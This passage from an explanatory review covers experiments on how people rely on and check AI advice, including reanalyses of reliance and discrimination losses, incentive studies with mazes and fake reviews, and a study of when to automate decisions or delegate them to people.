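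Guo and colleagues also compare the group that saw the heatmap with the group that saw the AI's accuracy. Reliance loss was similar in both, but discrimination loss was smaller in the group that saw the accuracy. The reanalysis measures these losses but doesn't explain them. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people tell when the AI was better than they were, but it is hard to see how, because the same 87% appeared beside every review.

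No participant judged the same review both with and without the AI, so the unaided answers have to come from other people. If researchers paired each participant with someone who saw only the review, a participant who ignored the AI would appear to follow it in about half of the cases where the other person disagreed with the AI. This is because two people who are both nearly guessing often give different answers, and one of those answers will match the AI's.

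### LSAT questions: following the AI in the wrong cases

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had already noticed that in earlier experiments with AI explanations, including the one with hotel reviews, the AI alone did better than people working with it. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. One task was 20 multiple-choice questions like those in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI got 65% of them right, and people in a pilot study got 67%.

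About 100 people took part in each version. Those who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were 20.1% more accurate than people working alone, and also more accurate than the AI. Other participants also saw written explanations for the AI's first choice, its top two choices, or one or two choices depending on its confidence. None of these produced a significant further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer even when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance.

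Guo and colleagues confirm that participants achieved complementary performance and that explanations didn't help. They also find that participants followed the AI more often than the rational agent would, but this over-reliance explains little of the loss, most of which came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Participants achieved only a small part of the possible gain over the rational baseline.

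Matching the accuracy of people and the AI left much more room for improvement than in the hotel experiment. If people and the AI made mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on about 88% of questions, 21 points more than people alone. Over-reliance can do little harm here, partly because each question has four options. When the person and the AI choose different wrong answers, following the AI raises the reliance level but doesn't reduce accuracy.

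The finding suggests that telling participants to trust the AI less would address only the smaller loss, from over-reliance. Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that help people recognise where the AI is likely to fail, instead of explanations that only describe how it reached its answer.

The size of the discrimination loss is also uncertain. The agent's signal includes the question, and because there were only 20 questions, the agent can learn the correct answer to each from the data, while a participant has to work it out. Some of the loss would disappear with a more realistic agent.

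The reanalysis also replaces the original payoff with one point per correct answer. Participants earned 30 cents per correct answer, plus bonuses of $1, $2 and $3 for reaching 30%, 50% and 85% accuracy. Getting more questions right never lowers the pay, so if the questions are independent, the bonuses don't change which answer is best, but they do change how much a mistake costs. For someone with 16 correct answers, the 17th was worth at least $1.30.

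### Re-arrest: probabilities and yes-or-no answers

In the third experiment, Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton (2021) asked people to predict whether offenders in Pennsylvania would be arrested again. Participants gave both a probability and a yes-or-no answer for each offender. One group saw the AI's prediction from the start. The other group answered first, then saw the prediction and could revise their answers. This order was meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number you see. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed part of these data, reports that the study had 531 participants and that the AI was right in 67% of the reanalysed cases.

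Fogliato and colleagues found that people's yes-or-no answers didn't follow consistently from their probabilities. They found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups.

Guo and colleagues put both kinds of answer on one scale, with the payoff

1 − (answer − outcome)²,

where a re-arrest and an answer of "yes" both count as 1. Participants scored higher with probabilities, and Guo and colleagues conclude that people are better at the probability task.

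Much of that difference comes from the scoring rule. As with the flight delays, someone who is unsure can expect a higher score from reporting an honest probability than from answering "yes" or "no". Even a person who reported 50% for every offender would score 0.75, well above the 0.67 that the AI's yes-or-no predictions would earn in Berger and colleagues' cases. Comparing each kind of answer with people's unaided answers gives better evidence. With the AI, participants' probabilities were better than their unaided answers, while their yes-or-no answers were about as good as before. This could happen if the AI often moved a probability in the right direction but not far enough to change the yes-or-no answer.

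Guo and colleagues also disagree that anchoring made no difference. Participants in the two groups scored about the same, but the rational baseline was slightly higher for those who saw the AI's prediction first, so they did worse relative to what was possible. They had a higher reliance loss and a slightly lower discrimination loss. This suggests that answering before seeing the prediction helps people follow the AI about as often as they should, but doesn't help them choose the right cases in which to follow it.

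This is the least secure of the three reanalyses. The participants who saw the prediction first gave no unaided answers to the same cases, so their reliance level depends on other people's answers. The result also seems to reverse in Guo and colleagues' check with the lower bound, where they write that seeing the prediction first can improve the reliance loss. They nevertheless report that the check supports all their conclusions.

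### Too little reliance in other experiments

Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. The datasets include the hotel reviews, the re-arrest predictions and two tasks from Bansal and colleagues' study, but not that study's LSAT questions. The method comes from signal detection theory, which distinguishes between people's ability to tell right advice from wrong and their general willingness to accept advice.

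People adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong. Out of 100 typical cases, the AI disagreed with people and was right in 21 and wrong in 13. People would therefore get about 17.5 of these 34 cases right, compared with 21 if they always followed the AI. Berger and colleagues conclude that people followed AI advice too rarely and were also poor at telling when it was right.

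The LSAT participants followed the AI too often, so neither over-reliance nor under-reliance is a general rule. More consistently, people were poor at telling good advice from bad. The remedy also depends on the task. For hotel reviews, Berger and colleagues calculate that following the AI more often would have been enough to match a more accurate procedure they tested. For book reviews, where people and the AI were both right more than 80% of the time, people would have needed to become much better at judging which advice to follow.

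In that procedure, a person and the AI answer separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides any disagreement. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Unlike Berger and colleagues' measures of advice-taking, this procedure doesn't use hindsight, so its results show that some of the missed accuracy was attainable. It requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and that person brings additional information.

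### Deepfakes: what people's answers contained

In their later work on complementary information, Guo and colleagues measured how much a rational agent could learn from people's answers in a 2022 experiment by Matthew Groh and colleagues. In that experiment, 5,524 people estimated the probability that a video was a deepfake, saw an AI's prediction and could then change their answer.

Guo and colleagues scored the answers by squared error. An agent with no information reports 50% every time and scores 0.75. The agent with full information sees seven features of each video, such as blurriness or a flickering face, and the answers from people alone, the AI alone, and people assisted by the AI. The difference between the two agents' scores is the available information value.

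| Answers the agent sees | Share of available information value |
|---|---|
| People alone | about 15% |
| People with AI | about 30% |
| AI alone | about 65% |

Participants could have preserved all the information in the AI's prediction by giving it as their final answer, but their final answers contained less than half as much information. Poor calibration can't explain the gap, because if participants had only exaggerated every probability in a consistent way, the rational agent could have corrected for it.

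Knowing whether a face flickered added more to people's answers than to the AI's, so people could have gained more by paying attention to it. Knowing whether a video showed someone with dark skin added more to the AI's predictions than to people's answers, which suggests that people's answers already reflected more of that information. Seeing the AI's predictions barely changed how much these video features could add to people's answers, apart from a slight change for flickering faces.

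Guo and colleagues take this to mean that people rely on AI predictions without processing the information in them. But if people had copied the predictions, their answers would have carried about 65% of the available value instead of 30%. More likely, they moved part of the way towards the AI, or some people followed it and others didn't.

The comparison may also make the AI look better than it is. Berger and colleagues describe the dataset as containing only 54 videos, and the AI gave one fixed prediction for each. An agent that learns from the same data can use an unusual prediction, such as 37%, to identify a particular video and tell whether it is fake. People's answers to the same video vary, so they don't identify it this way. "Available" information includes only the seven features and the recorded answers, so it omits anything else a careful viewer might notice.

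Guo and colleagues again chose the payoff themselves, using squared error. Groh and colleagues had used the average distance between the answer and the truth, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Squared error is better for measuring information, but it may not reflect what participants were trying to achieve.

### Does more new information lead to better decisions?

Guo and colleagues also examined 34,783 predictions that Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues collected in 2022. In four tasks, 1,088 people stated their confidence before and after seeing an AI's confidence. The table compares how much the AI's confidence could have improved people's answers with how much their squared error actually fell.

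| Task | Complementary value of the AI | Fall in people's error |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the AI's complementary value predicts how much people improve. This holds for the first three tasks, but in the cities task, where complementary value was lowest, people's error fell more than twice as much as in the census task. The evidence is weak because there are only four tasks, which also differ in other ways. In every task, people achieved at most 37% of the potential gain measured by the AI's complementary value.

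### Chest X-rays: information on both sides

Guo and colleagues used records from a large teaching hospital in Boston to study what doctors and AI could add to each other's readings of chest X-rays. The state is whether a patient had a heart problem, as indicated by two blood tests. The human decisions are radiologists' written reports, which a program reduced to positive, negative or uncertain.

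The researchers trained five image-recognition models and tested them on 12,229 X-rays. Given one patient with the condition and one without, the models assigned the higher risk to the patient with it 76% to 78% of the time. Each model added to the reports at least 20% of the total available information value, and the reports added information to every model. VisionTransformer was more valuable than the other models at every payoff threshold tested, so a hospital could prefer it without first deciding how bad each kind of mistake is.

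No radiologist saw these models' predictions, so the results measure how much the models could add, not how much radiologists would rely on them. They may overstate that potential, because reducing a detailed report to one of three labels discards some of what the radiologist wrote. The analysis still gives reason to test the models with radiologists and to find out what radiologists know that the models don't get from the images.

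### Old AI systems and new ones

All the AI systems in these reanalyses predate 2025 or use older designs. The hotel model counted words, the re-arrest model was a form of regression, and the X-ray models used designs from 2021 or earlier. The most recent system in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets was ChatGPT 3.5, which judged news headlines. The sizes of the losses are therefore weak evidence of how people use current AI.

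A better AI could also change which loss is larger. Suppose the LSAT experiment had used an AI that was right 95% of the time, while people remained at 67%. If their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would be right on about 98% of questions, so always choosing correctly between their answers would add only about three points to the AI's accuracy. In that case, as with the hotel reviews, participants could lose far more by following the AI too rarely than gain by catching its mistakes.

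## Experiments that vary effort and rewards

In the reanalysed experiments, people accepted a lot of wrong advice, but the original researchers hadn't varied how hard the advice was to check or how large the penalty was for a mistake. The data couldn't show whether people had decided that checking wasn't worth the effort. Other experiments vary both. The customs clerk's rule implies that people should check more when checking gets easier or the penalty for a mistake gets larger.

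*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this in five studies with 731 people. Earlier experiments, including the one with LSAT questions, had found that explanations don't stop people from accepting wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that reading those explanations took about as much effort as doing the task, so the explanations didn't make the answers easier to check.

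### Mazes with easy and hard checks

Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. It was right on 80% of mazes, while people in pilot studies solved 83.5% alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Wrong routes passed through a wall, so anyone who traced the line carefully could find the error. Participants practised with feedback and then solved the test mazes without it. The researchers never told participants the AI's accuracy. They defined overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

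Study 1 had 340 participants. Half saw only the AI's suggestion and half also saw the route. Within each group, half solved easy and medium mazes and half solved hard ones. Among people who saw only the suggestion, overreliance was higher on medium mazes than on easy ones. Seeing the route made no clear difference on easy mazes, as the researchers had predicted, or on medium mazes, where they had predicted a benefit. On hard mazes, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. The researchers had expected this benefit to depend on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, but they found no evidence that it did.

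Study 2 added 170 people who got the route in words ("left, up, right") and compared them with the 170 from Study 1 who saw it drawn. Both versions contain the same information, so an agent for whom thinking took no effort would do equally well with either. Overreliance was higher with the written route on both medium and hard mazes, and people who got it did no better than those who got no route.

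Study 3, which the researchers hadn't preregistered, tried to make errors obvious on hard mazes. It compared 31 new participants with 255 from the earlier studies. For 16 of the new participants, a wrong route stopped at the wall, and for the other 15 it turned blue beyond the wall. Nobody in the blue group accepted a wrong suggestion, although this covers only about 45 decisions. Stopping the route at the wall worked better than showing no route or a written one, but there was no clear difference between it and an ordinary drawn route.

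In Study 4, 114 people solved hard mazes for one cent each in one half of the session and 50 cents each in the other. Half of them saw the drawn route. Overreliance was lower at the higher rate, and the route again reduced it.

| Comparison | Difference in overreliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Study 1: medium minus easy, no route | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| Study 1: no route minus drawn route, easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
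| Study 1: no route minus drawn route, medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Study 1: no route minus drawn route, hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Study 2: written minus drawn route, medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Study 2: written minus drawn route, hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Study 3: drawn route minus route that stops, hard | 1.48 (−0.49 to 3.60) |
| Study 4: one cent minus 50 cents, hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
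| Study 4: no route minus drawn route, hard | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |

These figures are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points. If they are differences in log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes, then 1.74 would correspond to a fall from 50% to 15%, and 0.93 to a fall from 50% to 28%.

The two bonuses in Study 4 justify very different amounts of effort. A participant who expects the AI to be wrong on one maze in five gains at most 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents by checking a maze with a 50-cent bonus, and 0.2 cents by checking one with a one-cent bonus. For someone who values their time at the studies' base pay of $4 for 20 minutes, a check is worth up to 30 seconds at the high bonus and less than one second at the low one. At one cent per maze, accepting every suggestion unchecked earns the most for the time spent, although Vasconcelos and colleagues would count it as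 severe overreliance.

Their measure also can't distinguish checking more often from checking more accurately. A person who studies a hard maze for a minute, overlooks the wall and accepts the suggestion counts the same as one who never looked. A drawn route makes checking quicker, but it also makes a check more likely to find the error. The first three studies therefore show that people accept fewer errors when errors are easier to find, but not that they choose to check more often. Study 4 is better evidence of a choice because it offers a bonus, which doesn't change what is on the screen.

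### The price of an explanation

Study 5 measured how many credits participants would give up for an explanation. Each of the 76 participants chose between solving a maze for 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and solving it for fewer credits with the route as well. The lower offer started at 50 credits and changed with each choice. After five choices, the difference between 100 credits and the final offer served as the measure of how much that participant valued the route.

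Half the participants made these choices for both easy and medium mazes. They gave up 17.0 more credits for the route on medium mazes than on easy ones (95% interval 5.2 to 28.7). The other half compared drawn and written routes on medium mazes and gave up 18.6 more credits, or just under two cents, for the drawn one (95% interval 9.5 to 27.8).

This comes closer than the other four studies to measuring the cost of checking, but it doesn't isolate that cost, because the price of a route reflects both the effort it saves and the higher chance of a correct, paid answer. Under the published formula for adjusting offers, someone who chose the route every time would end with an offer of about 33 credits, so the measured value can't exceed 67 and may understate strong preferences.

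### Raising the stakes without a way to check

Money had much less effect in *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), which asked online workers to identify fake hotel reviews. Participants judged 16 reviews, and after each judgment they saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Of the 85 people in the analysis, 40 expected fixed pay. The other 45 expected to lose 80 cents from a $2 bonus for each mistake in the "high stakes" half of the task, and 10 cents from a $1 bonus for each mistake in the "low stakes" half.

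Compared with people on fixed pay, those in the high-stakes half more often switched from a wrong answer to right advice, and they resisted wrong advice about as well. Haduong and Smith conclude that pressure makes reliance more appropriate. However, the effect size was only 0.023 on a scale from 0 (no difference between the groups) to 1 (complete separation), and accuracy was 48% in both cases. In the low-stakes half, people were slightly worse than those on fixed pay at resisting wrong advice. People spent an average of 69 seconds considering advice at high stakes and 63 at low stakes, but times varied too much for this to be clear evidence of extra effort. In a second experiment with 76 people, where the AI also highlighted influential words, high stakes had no detectable benefit and accuracy was 49%.

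Participants had little opportunity to respond to the stakes. They could reread a review but had no way to find out whether it was genuine. The AI's answers were nearly useless because the researchers had chosen reviews on which it was wrong half the time. It flagged four of the 11 fake reviews and two of the seven genuine ones.

The stakes in the two halves also differed less than they appeared to. In the high-stakes half, three mistakes used up the whole bonus. Someone who is right 48% of the time has only a 12% chance of making fewer than three mistakes in eight reviews. Getting one more review right is therefore worth about 10 cents on average to that person, the same as in the low-stakes half.

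### Paying people to solve the task themselves

Holstein and colleagues rewarded people for working without the AI. They start from Bansal and colleagues' confidence threshold for accepting an AI's answer, q − r/L, where q is the person's own accuracy, r the cost of solving the task and L the loss from a mistake. Adding a bonus θ for each correct answer that the person works out alone changes the threshold to

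q + (θq − r)/L.

If θ = r/q, the bonus exactly offsets the effort, and the person should follow whichever party is more likely to be right. For someone who is right half the time and whose effort costs two pence, that bonus is four pence.

To test such bonuses, the researchers gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they could accept the AI's answer or choose their own. Every participant saw the AI's confidence as one of four bands, from very low to very high.

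| | No bonus | Bonus on every photo | Bonus only when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p, plus 3p if solved alone | 3p, plus 6p if solved alone |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photos completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses greatly reduced how often people pressed "accept", but part of that drop did not reflect less agreement with the AI. Some participants wrote that they chose to solve photos even when they already agreed with the AI, just to collect the bonus.

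Holstein and colleagues conclude that the targeted bonus improved decisions, especially on photos where people usually do better than the AI, for which accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. The overall gain was one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. A gain that small wouldn't be statistically significant in an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60, although it was in the researchers' weighted test. The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by photos completed gives roughly 16.3 correct answers without a bonus, 17.0 with a bonus on every photo and 15.4 with the targeted one, so the targeted bonus would be the worst choice for an employer who wanted as many correct labels as possible in five minutes. It would make more sense for an employer who lost far more from a wrong label than from a missing one.

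### When people could say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let 3,132 people decline to answer any question instead of following or overriding an AI. In five experiments, they asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that the AI, a language model called Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

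The first two experiments, with 314 and 310 people, offered no reward for accuracy. Participants without AI declined 36% of questions in the first experiment and 44% in the second, compared with 6% and 3% for those who could ask the AI. In the other three experiments, a random half of participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of questions that people declined, then the percentage they got right.

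| Experiment | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 812 people | 17 / 28 | 21 / 33 | 1 / 10 | 2 / 17 |
| 843 people, with constant reminders of the stakes | 32 / 28 | 41 / 27 | 2 / 11 | 8 / 16 |
| 853 people, with AI answers shown automatically | 35 / 27 | 39 / 27 | 1 / 7 | 7 / 14 |

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reported that money "barely helped". Where people could choose whether to ask the AI, those with money at stake asked a little less often, about 4.9 times instead of 5.4 in one experiment and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the other. Their accuracy rose by five to seven percentage points. The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of stakes on declining, but found no evidence of this in any of the three experiments.

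Under this payment rule, answering pays more than declining on average only if the chance of being right exceeds 50%. In the experiment with reminders, people without AI answered 59% of questions and got 46% of those right, so they lost an average of half a cent per question, while people with AI lost six cents. Both groups would have done better by declining every time. Without stakes, a wrong answer cost nothing, so participants had no financial reason to decline.

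Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the sharp drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was usually wrong. That argument relies on hindsight, because participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen the questions to make the AI fail. Someone who expected the AI to be right 70% of the time would expect to gain four cents by following it and nothing by declining to answer. Expecting that accuracy wasn't absurd, since the researchers found that several leading models were often right on all but the hardest of the six questions. The stakes gave participants a reason to wonder how reliable the AI was, but they couldn't find out from the experiment itself.

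In these experiments, access to AI made people's answers worse. Participants with AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they would have got right alone. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people also become this much less likely to decline a question when the AI is usually correct.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers that people could check by working through them. In their first study, access to an AI raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 15 points when the AI was wrong. A later study added payment and feedback for each puzzle, but wrong advice still reduced accuracy. According to the marketing agency Winsome Marketing, the payment was 20 cents per correct answer plus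 a lottery entry. The study introduced payment and feedback together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

### Recording the checks themselves

Most of these experiments infer checking from the final answer. Three from 2026 recorded it while people used language models.

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) varied the effort of checking by giving people short or long videos. Their 917 participants answered questions about YouTube videos, and the researchers logged whether each person had watched the part that contained the answer. Some participants had an AI assistant that was helpful for two rounds and gave false answers in the third. In that third round, these participants answered 45% of questions about videos under a minute without watching the relevant part, compared with 60% for videos of one to five minutes.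 About 20% of the answers they gave without watching were correct.

This result fits the prediction that people check more when checking takes less effort. Some of the difference may instead arise because the relevant part of a long video is harder to find, since people without AI also sometimes missed it. Skipping the video was reasonable until the AI began to deceive people. With the helpful assistant, people who hadn't watched the relevant part were only five to eight percentage points less accurate than those who had.

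People also differ in how readily they check. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a browser extension to record which pages 199 people opened while answering six questions with a chatbot. The chatbot was right half the time, and participants earned 10 pence for each correct answer. Whether someone checked depended more on the person, including their prior trust in chatbots, than on the chatbot's answer. Some people always checked and others never did. Consulting another AI predicted higher accuracy, while web search did not.

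Even someone who knew the chatbot was wrong half the time would gain at most five pence by checking an answer. At the study's pay of £12.50 an hour, participants earned that much in about 14 seconds. People who checked everything probably had motives other than money, such as curiosity or a wish to do the task well. Yazan and colleagues excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. This removes careless participants, but may also remove people who had correctly worked out that checking didn't pay.

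An explanation can also lead people to check outside sources less. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 people a language model's answers to eight medical questions, half of them wrong, and logged link clicks and web searches. One group saw each answer broken into linked claims, each with its own uncertainty. This group searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and clicked fewer links. They also searched more often when the model was wrong (34%) than when it was right (16%), a difference that wasn't clear in the group without uncertainty information.

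The display changed how people checked, but accuracy was about 65% in both groups and the time taken did not differ significantly. Better-targeted searches could have made the display valuable, even without more searches, by improving accuracy or speed.

Without such logs, researchers have to rely on what people report. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified language-model output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. Some said they checked more when an error would matter more, as a cost-benefit model predicts, but the figures don't show how often participants actually checked.

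### Why money mattered more in some experiments

The experiments that paid for accuracy differ in more than the size of the payment.

| Task | Gain from a right answer instead of a wrong one | Information about the AI's accuracy | Way to check | Effect of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 1 or 50 cents | Practice with feedback | Trace the path | Fewer errors accepted |
| Fake reviews | About 10 cents at both stakes | None | Reread the review | Close to none |
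| Distorted photos | 3 to 9 pence | Confidence bands | Look again | Far fewer acceptances, similar accuracy |
| Film questions | 0 or 20 cents | None | Recall the film or search elsewhere | Small gain in accuracy |

The clearest benefit came from the mazes, where the difference in pay was largest, practice revealed how often the AI erred, and people could check the answer conclusively. The fake reviews had none of these features. This pattern supports the cost-benefit account, since a larger reward can't improve decisions if extra effort reveals nothing. It also suggests that a weak response to money is poor evidence that people don't care about mistakes.

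Four experiments can't show which feature mattered most. In the maze study, each person worked at both rates of pay, so participants could easily notice the difference and some may have guessed what the researchers expected. In the film study, each person saw only one payment rule. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record outside searches, so some of the accuracy people gained when money was at stake may have come from those searches.

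### How much checking would have been best

A change in the predicted direction doesn't show that people chose the right amount of effort. Suppose tracing a maze route takes 10 seconds and always reveals any error. At the base rate of pay, this costs about 3.3 cents of a participant's time. Participants should check every 50-cent maze, where the gain is 10 cents, and no one-cent mazes. If they checked 60% of the one-cent mazes and 75% of the 50-cent mazes, the experiment would confirm the prediction even though they checked too many one-cent mazes and too few 50-cent ones.

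To tell the difference, researchers need to know how much effort a check takes, how often it finds an error and how accurate the person thinks the AI is. Time is a rough measure of effort, but a minute of hard concentration may be more unpleasant than a minute of watching a video. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that effort is difficult to observe and varies between people and tasks, so an employer would struggle to set the bonus their formula recommends.

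Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky registered a trial in August 2026, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, that would measure more of these quantities. They plan to have 400 people count objects in pictures, with an AI that is right two thirds of the time. A correct answer earns 25 cents, and a wrong one costs 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the group. Copying the AI therefore earns an average of 12.5, 8.3 or 4.2 cents per picture. The researchers will record separately whether people look at the AI's answer and whether they adopt it. They will also ask people to estimate the AI's accuracy and their own accuracy with and without it.

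Participants then state how much they would pay to use the AI for another 30 pictures. Someone in the middle group who expects the AI to raise their accuracy by two percentage points would expect to gain 30 × 0.02 × 50 = 30 cents. If that person offers 50 cents, the extra 20 cents may reflect the effort they expect to save. The registry entry, last updated in September 2026, has no results.

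## Experiments that vary what people know about the AI

People willing to check an AI's advice can still use it badly if they don't know how good the AI is or which parts of its answer are new to them. Five experiments gave people different information about a case or an AI and measured whether their decisions improved.

### Pointing out what people lack

Guo and colleagues tested their measure of complementary information in a preregistered experiment on house prices. Each of the 421 participants estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features, then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's predictions. The researchers renamed two of the features, the year of remodelling and a quality rating, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled the numbers, so that participants could see the values but not interpret them.

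One AI used all six features, and the other used only the four readable ones. The researchers added noise to the six-feature AI's data so that the two were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. The six-feature AI could still improve people's own estimates by about 75% more than the other AI could.

Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw how many dollars each feature added to or subtracted from it, as calculated by SHAP, a standard explanation method. The rest saw the same dollar figures, with highlights on the features that gave the AI the most information that people's unaided estimates lacked. The table shows how far participants' average error fell, in percentage points.

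| | Prediction only | Dollar figures | Dollar figures and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-feature AI | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Four-feature AI | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that an AI with more complementary information helps people more. But across all three displays, the six-feature AI, which had more of this information, reduced error by 6.24 points and the four-feature AI by 5.96, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.555). Without highlights, the six-feature AI helped slightly less than the four-feature AI. There is better evidence that highlights made the six-feature AI more useful. They seem to have made the four-feature AI less useful, so averaged over both AIs, error fell by about six points with every display.

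With the six-feature AI, people who saw highlights ended up no closer to its predictions on average than people who saw none. The extra gain therefore probably came from using the predictions more selectively. That would mean a smaller discrimination loss, but Guo and colleagues did not calculate that loss.

The researchers built the complementarity into the task and describe the experiment as a proof of concept, so it can't show how often real AI systems have information that people lack. The significance tests also treat a participant's 12 answers as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Participants had little money at stake, since someone who used every prediction perfectly would have earned only about five cents more with the six-feature AI than with the other.

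### Radiologists with and without AI

In the house-price experiment, the AI had information that people lacked, but doctors often have information that the AI lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information about the case, which the AI did not have. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions did not improve it on average.

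The trials are not recent; one ran from January to May 2022, according to the registry entry *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023).

To find out why the predictions didn't help, the researchers compared the radiologists with a Bayesian agent, who combines evidence by the rules of probability. They had radiologists assess the same cases with and without AI, and estimated how much weight each source received in the final assessment:

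log-odds of final assessment = c × log-odds from own evidence + b × log-odds from AI.

If the condition has a prior probability of 50% and the radiologist's own evidence is independent of the AI's, a Bayesian agent gives each a weight of 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.87 for their own evidence and 0.26 for the AI's.

The doctors also treated the AI's signal as independent of their own information, an error called correlation neglect. Underweighting the AI partly offsets this error but doesn't correct it in each case, because a fixed weight of a quarter can be too high when its signal repeats what a doctor has already seen and too low when it adds something new.

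Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is best to send cases either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. So showing doctors the AI's predictions may not be enough to combine their information, even when each has something to add, as in the reanalysis of hospital X-rays.

### Which cases to automate, delegate or share

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ask how an organisation should divide up its cases if it can't correct people's mistakes. They consider yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. Their method depends on one function, V(x), which is the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after learning that the AI puts the chance of "true" at x. The AI alone is right with probability

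max{x, 1 − x}.

The organisation should automate a case when this exceeds V(x) and otherwise give it to a person. A rational person who sees the AI's figure would do at least as well as the AI, so automation can improve accuracy only if people use that figure badly.

In July 2024, the researchers measured V(x) by having 1,501 people each judge 30 statements from a database of claims based on Wikipedia. Participants were told that about 65% of the statements were true. For each statement, they saw the probability that it was true according to GPT-4o, which had no internet access. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities against the true answers and told participants so. Participants could also search the web. After giving their own probability for each statement, they saw the right answer. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance to win $20 that increased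 with the accuracy of their probabilities.

Participants classified 73.5% of statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. But they did much better than the AI on some statements and much worse on others. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it put the chance below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had copied it.

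The best policy is therefore to automate the statements outside that range and give people the rest. Whether people should also see the AI's figure depends on the shape of V(x). The estimated curve was roughly convex, so people do at least as well with exact figures as with averages of them. For example, the curve predicts 73% accuracy when people see a figure of 24% and 79% when they see 81%, but only 67% when they know only that 65% of statements are true.

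In September 2024, the researchers tested five policies on about 2,000 new participants. The table also shows the result of letting the AI decide everything. The times are averages over all statements, including automated ones, which take no human time.

| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's figure | 68.9% | 48 s |
| People decide everything, with one of three rough figures | 72.5% | 45 s |
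| People decide everything, with the exact figure | 72.3% | 45 s |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its figure | 74.7% | 16 s |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its figure | 74.9% | 20 s |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 0 s |

All five results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions from the first experiment. Showing people the AI's figure helped when they had to decide every case. When the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its figure on the rest added only 0.2 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

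The ranking changes if human time has a cost. At $10 an hour, 16 seconds per statement costs about 4.4 cents, or $4.40 per 100 statements. In return, the organisation gets 1.4 more correct classifications per 100 statements than it would from the AI alone. It should let the AI decide everything unless each additional correct classification is worth more than about $3.

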